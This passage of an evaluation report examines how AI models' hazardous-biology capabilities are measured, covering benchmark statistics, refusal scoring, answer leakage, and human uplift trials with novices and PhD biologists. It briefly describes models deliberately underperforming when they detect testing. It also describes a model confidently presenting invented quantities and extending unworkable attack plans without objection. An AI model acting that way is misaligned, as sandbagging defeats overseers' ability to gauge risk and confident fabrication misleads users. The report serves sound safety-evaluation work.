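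The small number of models is a more general problem. Spagliardi and colleagues held back ten models to check each result, which left only 19 to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question, whereas tests for people often have thousands of takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often do not meet the human testing conditions for which the standard methods were designed.

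Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable the estimates can be. They split their models into two halves, fitted the formula to each, and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. If a question divides a small group of models perfectly, its estimated discrimination becomes almost infinite. Adding a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised the figure to 68%. Estimates for individual questions therefore deserve caution when they are based on a few dozen models, even if the ranking of models looks stable.

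### Three abilities from eight safety benchmarks

In the largest study of this kind, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 questions. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The others test whether a model also refuses harmless requests, how it handles health questions where harm depends on context, and whether it tells the truth. The benchmarks measure how models behave, not how much hazardous knowledge they have, so the study is mainly useful here as a demonstration of the method.

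The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to find a few underlying abilities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. For the 134 models with complete data, one underlying ability accounted for 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%. They chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

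The number is uncertain, because another version of one of the statistical checks supported only two. The names are also interpretations. Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, was grouped with the truthfulness test and not with the main refusal tests.

However, the analysis also found that models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average safety score would hide this tradeoff, and a model can raise its average by refusing more of everything if the average includes more tests of refusal than of helpfulness. In September 2026, Ai2, an AI research institute, found that a single benchmark, WildJailbreak, also measured more than one trait. Answers to its harmful prompts mostly reflected safety, while answers to its harmless prompts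 were more closely related to general reasoning.

A small number of questions was enough to reproduce the full scores. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions predicted a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random questions, and cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. Fixed tests of 25 questions, one for each of the three abilities, reduced the error compared with random questions by about 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

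Short tests would let developers check a model many times during training, but they are less suitable for ruling out a dangerous capability. Ten questions can predict a model's average score because its answers to different questions are correlated, but an attacker needs help with particular steps. A model with an average score might be unusually strong in one technique, and a ten-question test could easily miss that strength. The item estimates also apply only to models like those in the study, so testers would need to recalibrate a short test as models change.

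### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

A model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test may mostly reflect its general ability, the knowledge and reasoning that raise its scores on nearly every test. There are good reasons to expect a strong connection between the two. Persaud and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning tended to write better laboratory instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that scores on different capability benchmarks are strongly correlated. According to the summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Epoch AI placed about 40 benchmarks on a single scale of capability.

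Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered a model's WMDP biology score far more than its score on a broad academic test. WMDP scores therefore depend on specific knowledge as well as general ability, even if the two rise together in unaltered models.

Suppose that general ability and hazardous-knowledge scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. General ability would then account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the hazardous-knowledge scores, leaving less room for separate information than most people expect from a specialised test. But if those scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from general ability would still typically be off by about 6.5 points.

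The correlation would also be much weaker among the best models. A sample that runs from tiny models to the strongest has a very wide range of ability, and a wide range produces a high correlation. If the relationship stays the same but the range of general ability shrinks to a fraction u, the correlation falls from r to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and a group of leading models that covers a fifth of the original range, r′ is about 0.38. General tests could then predict roughly how dangerous a model's knowledge is compared with that of models from two years earlier, but rank this month's releases poorly.

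If scores on general benchmarks correlated strongly with scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, a developer could treat a gain on a general benchmark as an early warning before running a specialised test. The correlation would not make the specialised test invalid, because hazardous knowledge could really increase along with general ability. It also would not show that either score predicts uplift, since both scores can depend on memory and careful reading while neither test measures whether a novice could use the answers.

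A large gap between a model's scores on general ability and hazardous biology may be more informative than the correlation between them. If a model does much worse on hazardous biology than its general ability would predict, its developer may have removed the knowledge, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Testers can investigate which explanation is right, and one of the first things to check is whether the model refused to answer.

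### Refusals

When a model refuses a question, testers have to decide what score to give it. They can count the refusal as a wrong answer, drop the question, or count the refusal as correct, as OpenAI sometimes does to get a cautious estimate. If a model refuses a share f of the questions and scores s on the rest, its score on the full set could be anywhere from

(1 − f) · s to (1 − f) · s + f

The range is as wide as the share of refusals. SecureBio's April 2026 results on World Class Biology, its test of rare specialist knowledge, show how the choice can change a ranking. The calculations below assume that each published score covers only the questions the model answered.

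| Model | Refused | Refusals dropped | Counted as wrong | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last of the four if SecureBio excludes refused questions, and second if it counts them as wrong. If both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had answered every question, GPT-5.4 would have needed to get about a third of the ones it refused right to stay ahead of GPT-5.5. This assumes that GPT-5.5 would do as well on its own few refused questions as on the rest.

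The effect is more extreme on SecureBio's test of work with human pathogens. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 both outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If refusals counted as wrong, Opus 4 would score below 10%, and GPT-5.4 would need to answer every other question correctly to reach 65%, barely above GPT-5.5's 64.7%. Opus 4's score could fall anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide, depending on how it would have answered the questions it refused, so its result is almost useless as a measure of what it knows.

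Counting refusals as wrong roughly estimates how much help a user would get without trying to get around the refusals. Counting them as correct gives an upper limit, which is the safer figure for ruling out a capability. Dropping them is fair only if the refused questions are about as difficult for the model as the others, which may not hold because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous. As *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) explains, an average over part of a test mixes up the model's ability with the difficulty of that part.

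Item response theory can correct for difficulty by estimating a model's ability from whichever questions the model answered. The correction assumes that the refused questions test the same ability. This assumption could fail badly for a model trained on filtered data, which might answer ordinary virology questions well but know little about the pathogens it refuses to discuss.

A better solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks biological content, but the model itself still refused some tasks. Refusals were also hard to identify. In agent tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes said that it could not help and then offered an alternative that solved much of the original problem. For one set of agent tasks, SecureBio corrected the scores by leaving out every run that contained a refusal statement, including runs in which the model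 went on to earn points. The corrected scores could therefore miss help that a user would have received.

A model's refusal rate can also change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' answers to a set of 542 hazardous and harmless biology prompts. Between early October and early November 2026, most models barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Two testers who ran the same questions a month apart could therefore get different scores from nominally the same model.

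### Leaked answers and weak elicitation

Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. If a model would normally score s and has memorised a share m of the answers, it will score

s + m(1 − s)

A model that would otherwise score 50% gets 55% if it has memorised a random tenth of the answers. SecureBio recommends marker strings and private question sets as precautions.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique piece of text that test makers put in every file containing the questions so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on a file that contained it. The test may have leaked even if the model can't, because someone could have copied the questions without the string or discussed the answers elsewhere.

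Testers can check whether leaked answers have raised a model's score by comparing its score on published questions with its score on similar questions that have never been public. WMDP's 122 private biology questions are too few to detect a five-point gain this way. With 400 private questions, the standard error for a model that scores 50% would be 2.5 points, so that gain would be just detectable.

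An unusual pattern of answers can also suggest that a model has seen leaked answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe person-fit statistics, which measure how surprising a set of answers is for someone of the estimated ability. In exams for people, candidates who fail easy questions but pass much harder ones may have cheated. A model with leaked answers to the hard questions could show the same pattern, but one that had memorised answers to easy and hard questions alike would look more able.

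SecureBio says that the most realistic tests may be too hazardous to publish, so outsiders can't check them for mistakes. It suggests sharing them privately with independent auditors, which only partly solves the problem.

Weak elicitation lowers scores, while leakage raises them, so each error can hide the other. Testers may have little time to get a model's best performance. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for only eight days, and the model sometimes lost points on agent tasks through simple errors that a user might have caught, such as wrong indentation in a program.

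Published margins of error do not include uncertainty from the choice of questions or from elicitation. SecureBio gave a margin of ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test. That margin can only reflect variation between runs on the same questions. A different selection of 322 virology questions could easily move the score by about three points, and better elicitation could move it by an unknown amount.

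Averaging over runs can also understate what a persistent user would get from a model. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Repeated attempts are more useful in cybersecurity, where the user often knows immediately when one has worked, than in biology, where a novice may not be able to tell which of five answers is right.

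Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise they are being tested. Developers have an incentive to keep scores low if a high score would bring restrictions. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability continued to grow. Training a model to do badly on one test's style of question would be enough to produce a low score, so testers need to test the same knowledge in other formats before they rely on a low score.

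## Controlled trials of people using models on written tasks

A question-set score describes a model working alone, however carefully testers correct it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means done on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the same kinds of questions to novices, some of whom could use AI models while the rest had only the internet. Scale AI found in this study that the best model often did better alone than people using models. The study is the most direct check so far on whether a model's solo score predicts uplift.

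### Novices with the models' questions

Ten of the participants had no science background, and most of them had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person's results in the two conditions. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each, and worked either with models or without. Both groups counted as novices because they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

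Participants in the control condition could search the web but could not use a language model, and they had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results. Participants in the other condition could use several leading models of mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could request a long research report from Gemini once an hour. Every 30 minutes, all participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

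| Task set | Content | Number of tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Virology troubleshooting | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Biology research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
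| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | DNA design and robot programming | 3 | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

### How much the models helped

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval an odds ratio, which is different from a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. Multiplying the baseline odds of 0.05 / 0.95 by 4.16 gives odds equivalent to an accuracy of about 18%, so the 4.16 figure fits an odds ratio. From the same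 baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% with models.

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
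| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The control group's VCT score of 5.1% is close to what guessing would earn. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, that score would mean about 55% accuracy per statement, compared with 50% for guessing. The score with models would mean about 77%. But SecureBio built VCT by removing questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so non-experts with a web search were bound to do badly. The fivefold gain on VCT therefore applies to questions chosen because searching fails. Uplift matters most on those questions, but an attacker would also need plenty of information that a search does provide, and the gain there would be smaller.

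Four of the task sets had expert scores for comparison. Novices with models did better than the experts on three of them, including VCT and HPCT, while the experts did better on MBCT. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on VCT, HPCT and MBCT, while the experts had 15 to 30. No experts used models, so the trial also can't show whether novices with models can match experts who have them too.

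Long-Form Virology was the one set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so participants could read about the right method instead of having to search for it. If they are right, much of the models' value on such a task lies in finding the right source. Scale AI's summary of the trial places the largest gaps on the longer, more complex tasks, although Long-Form Virology was the longest task in the trial.

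### When the model does better alone

On MBCT, novices with models scored about half as much as the best model did by itself. On LAB-Bench, they were 18 points behind it. In both cases, they could have copied the models' answers.

Suppose that a novice adopts the model's answer on a share d of the questions and relies on their own work for the rest. If the model's solo accuracy is m and the novice's accuracy without it is n₀, then the novice's accuracy with the model is

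n₁ = d · m + (1 − d) · n₀

On VCT, n₀ was 5.1% and n₁ was 27.7%. Using o3's published score of 43.8% as m gives d = 58%. Using the 37.6% score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model participants used most, gives d = 70%. Novices did about as well as if they had trusted the model on 58% to 70% of the questions and ignored it on the rest. This description is rough because the trial used 60 of the 322 VCT questions and a sensible user would overrule the model mainly when it was wrong.

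Participants' notes suggest why they fell short. About 83% checked the models' answers against other sources, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. In one VCT task, a participant read in Claude's answer that water would work in a certain step and in Gemini's that it could make the cells come loose, and did outside research to settle the matter. An expert would probably have known which was right. A novice choosing between two confident explanations may well pick the wrong one. In this trial, though, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

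The solo score overstates what a typical novice achieved with the same model in 2025 by a factor of about two on MBCT and by almost nothing on HPCT, so no single discount would convert one figure into the other. The gap can also shrink without any improvement in the models, because a user who learns to paste in the question and accept the reply gets the solo score. A developer who lowers the solo score to account for unskilled users when estimating uplift is therefore assuming that those users won't improve.

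That shortcut requires a prewritten question. A novice with a real project has none to paste in, so a model's score on its own may be well above what even a novice who fully trusts the model would get.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam appear to contradict all this, but they are weak evidence that people add anything to a model's score. Novices with models scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, the set had 18 questions with one participant each, so 27.8% is five right answers, and the best model's score would be about four. The researchers also stopped using the set early because some participants had found the questions posted in full online.

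### Small groups and uneven conditions

Ten people took part in the written part of the trial. They answered about 200 different questions, so the results give a good idea of how much models helped these ten people, but a much poorer idea of how much models would help novices in general. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them before, so they may have been better at using a model than most newcomers, although they still scored lower than the model did alone. About 15 people attempted each coding task, so one person could change a group's average by more than ten points.

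Participants knew which condition they were in, because a chatbot has no convincing placebo. Those without models may have expected to fail and stopped sooner, which the rules allowed once they felt they were making no more progress. Most participants in the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but they also had little reason to keep working for the full 90 minutes. The platform recorded only the use of its own models, so it could not detect control participants who used another model elsewhere. Such cheating would make the measured uplift too small, while control participants giving up early would make it too large.

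Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial and the researchers added it, but only 11% of participants used it and it made no significant difference to the results. In Long-Form Virology, the instructions for people left out a required part worth three of the ten marking points in the last exercise, and two of the four models tested on their own refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros. The scores on that set are therefore not a sound basis for comparing people with models.

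Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A language model produced this figure by searching participants' notes for complaints, and it counted anyone who did not complain as having had no difficulty. It also labeled 22% of participants in the control condition as mentioning model refusals, although they had no model to use. The labels are evidently unreliable, and many of the questions look like ordinary laboratory problems that safeguards are not meant to block.

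### Plans and protocols marked by experts

An attacker would have to produce a plan that works from beginning to end, and separate questions do not test this. Other trials therefore have people write a long document, which experts then mark. In one of the first, a 2024 RAND study, experts, students and novices planned biological attacks, and access to a model made no significant difference. Participants used public models, which often refused to help. In OpenAI's trial the same year, 50 experts and 50 students took part, and the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. As with accuracy, the gains in completeness were small, at 0.82 points out of ten for experts and 0.41 for students. Both studies predate models that reason at length before answering.

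Anthropic then ran trials for its own models. In one, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies, of which only Anthropic had run such a trial as of July 2025.

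In a later, harder task, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence wrote a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Markers checked it against a 96-point rubric and looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic calculated this as 1.97 times the internet-only group's score, which implies that group scored about 0.34. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

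In the 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Taken at face value, this means a much stronger model provided less uplift than Opus 4.5. But people using Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures, averaging 4.3 compared with more than five for people using Opus 4.5. The control group for Mythos Preview had only six members and did slightly better than the earlier control group, which lowers the ratio regardless of the model's ability.

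The table gives the results of people using each model, next to the model's own VCT score. For Opus 4.5, it uses the slightly lower protocol score that Anthropic published later. With that score, the uplift would be about 1.8 instead of 1.97 if the control group's score did not change.

| Model | VCT, model alone | Protocol score, people with model | Critical failures out of 18 | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
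| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 0.64 | 4.3 | 3 |

Nobody has yet produced a protocol without a critical failure in these trials. The best ones, written with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, had two. An average of 4.3 may sound close to success, but suppose that each of the 18 checks fails equally often and independently of the others. The chance of passing all 18 is then

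(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%

or about one protocol in 140. Anthropic at first said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal, and before testing Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8 on experts' advice. By the same arithmetic, an average of 4.5 means that fewer than one protocol in 100 is free of critical failures, and an average of 1.8 means about 15 in 100. The stricter figure makes more sense as a sign that people can write workable protocols, but a developer who waits for it will not get much warning. A person with a flawed protocol might also find and fix some of the mistakes later, which marking on paper does not allow.

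Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself, as an agent with research tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the PhD biologists using the same model, and ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human participants. With only 12 people and five runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is little sign that the biologists improved on what the model could do alone. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same with novices, earlier models and short questions.

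### Trials of newer models

Later exercises have mostly compared users with each other. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists with people skilled at using language models, and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With six teams, though, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five even if team type made no difference.

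The graders estimated that such work would take between 40 and 95 working days without AI, while the teams had 16 hours. That would be a large time saving, which accuracy scores do not measure. However, no team attempted the task without a model, so the size of the saving depends on the graders' estimate.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. These results fit better with the model narrowing the gap between the groups than with it removing the gap. The specialists could still spot details that the model missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

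Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also gave people with PhDs outside chemistry significant uplift in planning chemical attacks, compared with a group that had only the internet. Experts found the plans plausible on paper but limited by untested physics and problems of scale. In a separate biological exercise, all five three-person teams chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

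Without a control group that lacks the model, an exercise can show that people did well but not how much the model helped. Such a group is getting harder to arrange, because someone who searches the web in 2026 will find AI-written text and AI summaries. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview tests measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were far weaker. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), an outside critique, accepts Anthropic's overall conclusion about that model but objects to how much of it depends on a few experts' opinions. Of the three chemists who rated the model's help with chemical weapons, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. The review favors using many more experts, and new automatic tests as well, because trials of this kind may become too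 slow as models improve.

### What people add, and what they fail to catch

Zhang and colleagues collected answers every half hour, which let them see the effect of follow-up questions. On most question sets, people with models kept improving as they worked and people without them hardly improved, so a single reply understates what a model can contribute over an afternoon.

Follow-up questions are less helpful to someone who starts from a bad idea. In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found cases where the participant proposed something unworkable and the model developed it further without pointing out the problem. No plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. Mythos 5.1 also tended to begin with optimistic plans and readily revised them, but only when challenged.

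The most important difference between a question set and a written project may be that later steps in a protocol build on earlier mistakes, whereas a wrong answer in a question set loses one mark and does not affect the next question. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 reported that it presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had found in a source, so they had to work the quantities out again to tell them apart. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

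Models make novices somewhat better judges of their own answers. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without. But someone who is wrong more than half the time when certain cannot reliably check a long procedure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible false answers might deter attackers better than refusals do, because an attacker can recognise a refusal and try something else.

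Biologists who tested Mythos Preview tended to say it helped them most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that they might have missed its errors there. The same doubt applies to any trial in which participants judge how useful a model was, which is a good reason to grade the finished work instead.

Models used to answer a question and stop, while a participant could spend 13 hours on a problem. Models can now work for hours as agents, so a test of a model alone can include some of this persistence, as Anthropic's five solo protocols did. Such a test may be a closer proxy for what people can achieve with the model than a set of short questions, and it doesn't require recruiting participants.

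### How well question scores predict the trials

Trials and question sets show an effect in the same direction. The models that did well on biology questions in 2025 also made novices much better at answering them. Mythos Preview scored nine points higher than Opus 4.6 on the VCT, and its users averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 users given the same number of days.

In other comparisons, test scores matched people's results less well. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were level on VCT, yet people using the newer model wrote worse protocols. They had one day less, which may fully explain the difference. Anthropic also ran a trial in which 20 molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours on proposals for new biological methods. The group with a model scored about twice as high as the group without, but Opus 4.6 gave no significant improvement over Opus 4.5. On an automatically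 graded test of similar "creative biology" questions, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and Opus 4.5 scored 52%. Either the trial was too small to detect a modest gain, or the extra correct answers didn't help people with PhDs.

The largest disagreement concerns how close the models are to expert-level help. Mythos Preview scores more than twice as high as the average virologist on VCT, but trained biologists with 16 hours and full use of the model still left an average of four fatal mistakes in a protocol for a virus already described in print. Someone who saw only the VCT score would probably have expected fewer mistakes. As with long attacks on a simulated network, success depends on getting a series of steps right.

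There are too few trials to turn a question score into an estimate of uplift. SecureBio hopes to use a few expensive studies to calibrate many cheap tests, but this would require repeating trials on one model after another with the same task, time limit and kind of participant. Anthropic has come closest, but the number of days allowed varied from trial to trial, and its groups had about ten people each.

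Whether written uplift becomes practical uplift also depends on who does the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares Zhang and colleagues' results with a trial by Hong and colleagues in which novices did the work by hand and gained much less from models. It points out that neither study covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then pays trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. Such a person would not need manual laboratory skill, but would still need a protocol without mistakes that would make the experiment fail, unless the people they hired corrected them.

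## Laboratory trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could ask leading AI models for help, and the rest had only the internet. The group with models was no more likely to complete the steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran. The trial is the largest public test of whether models help novices do hands-on biology.

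### Five tasks with safe materials

Most participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to one with the internet alone. The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

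There were five tasks:

- pipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, in which participants assembled two rings of DNA from supplied pieces
- virus production, in which they used cells to make a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, in which they measured how much of a harmless RNA a sample contained

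The core sequence was cell culture, cloning and virus production. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main outcome. Participants made the virus from DNA that staff supplied, not from the DNA rings they had assembled, so nobody carried out the complete workflow.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. They could repeat each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them.

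### Completion rates

Hong and colleagues published differences and ratios for most tasks, and the counts in the table follow from those figures.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
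| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest, and it is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with models also finished the task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one looks significant when models have no effect.

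The trial was too small, given how few participants completed the workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. With a true baseline of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (about 12% of the model group finishing) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). A result like this one would therefore be quite likely even if models had doubled the odds of success.

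Partial progress provides more data. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the last four tasks, all but the final step of cloning. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who drops out early also misses every later step of that task. Still, statistical models of how far people got put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

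Virus production is the hardest result to interpret. After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. They made the change before learning who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either one. But 14 people with models met the new target, while only 10 reached the task's halfway milestone, which was supposed to be easier and used a different measurement.

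### What the pooled estimate excludes

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five in one statistical model. In simplified form, the log-odds that person i succeeds at task t are

log(p / (1 − p)) = αₜ + uᵢ + (β + βₜ) · Mᵢ

Here αₜ reflects how easy task t is, uᵢ is person i's skill, and Mᵢ is 1 for someone with model access and 0 otherwise. β is the average effect of model access, and βₜ is how far the effect on task t departs from that average. The βₜ values come from a shared distribution, so data from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes.

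Hong and colleagues use the model to estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered test.

The interval makes a very large effect unlikely. In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An uplift that large is well above the interval for mid-2025 models. But the interval includes no effect, a small reduction in novices' success rate and a doubling of it. On a task that 10% of novices complete without AI, the interval corresponds to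 a success rate of 7% to 26% with AI.

The estimate is also an average over easy and hard tasks. Since 78% of the internet group passed the pipetting task and 55% passed cell culture, the ratios for those tasks could not have exceeded about 1.3 and 1.8. Uplift on a difficult step could be larger than the average. Gains on separate steps can also compound. If models raised the success rate by a factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. The trial showed little sign of compounding. The same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

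### High question scores and modest help

Active Site chose these models partly for their high scores on biology questions. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists on the VCT. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, describes the trial as a test of whether such ability would help a novice in a laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the results surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect.

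The contrast was clearest in cloning. Leading models had already beaten the expert scores on CloningScenarios, and Hong and colleagues expected AI to raise the success rate from 59% to 86%. The actual rates were 18% without models and 16% with them. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

A VCT question supplies the details the model needs, usually including an image, but 40% of the trial participants who had access to models never uploaded an image. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes a similar point about protocol questions. Finding errors planted in a published protocol does not show that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

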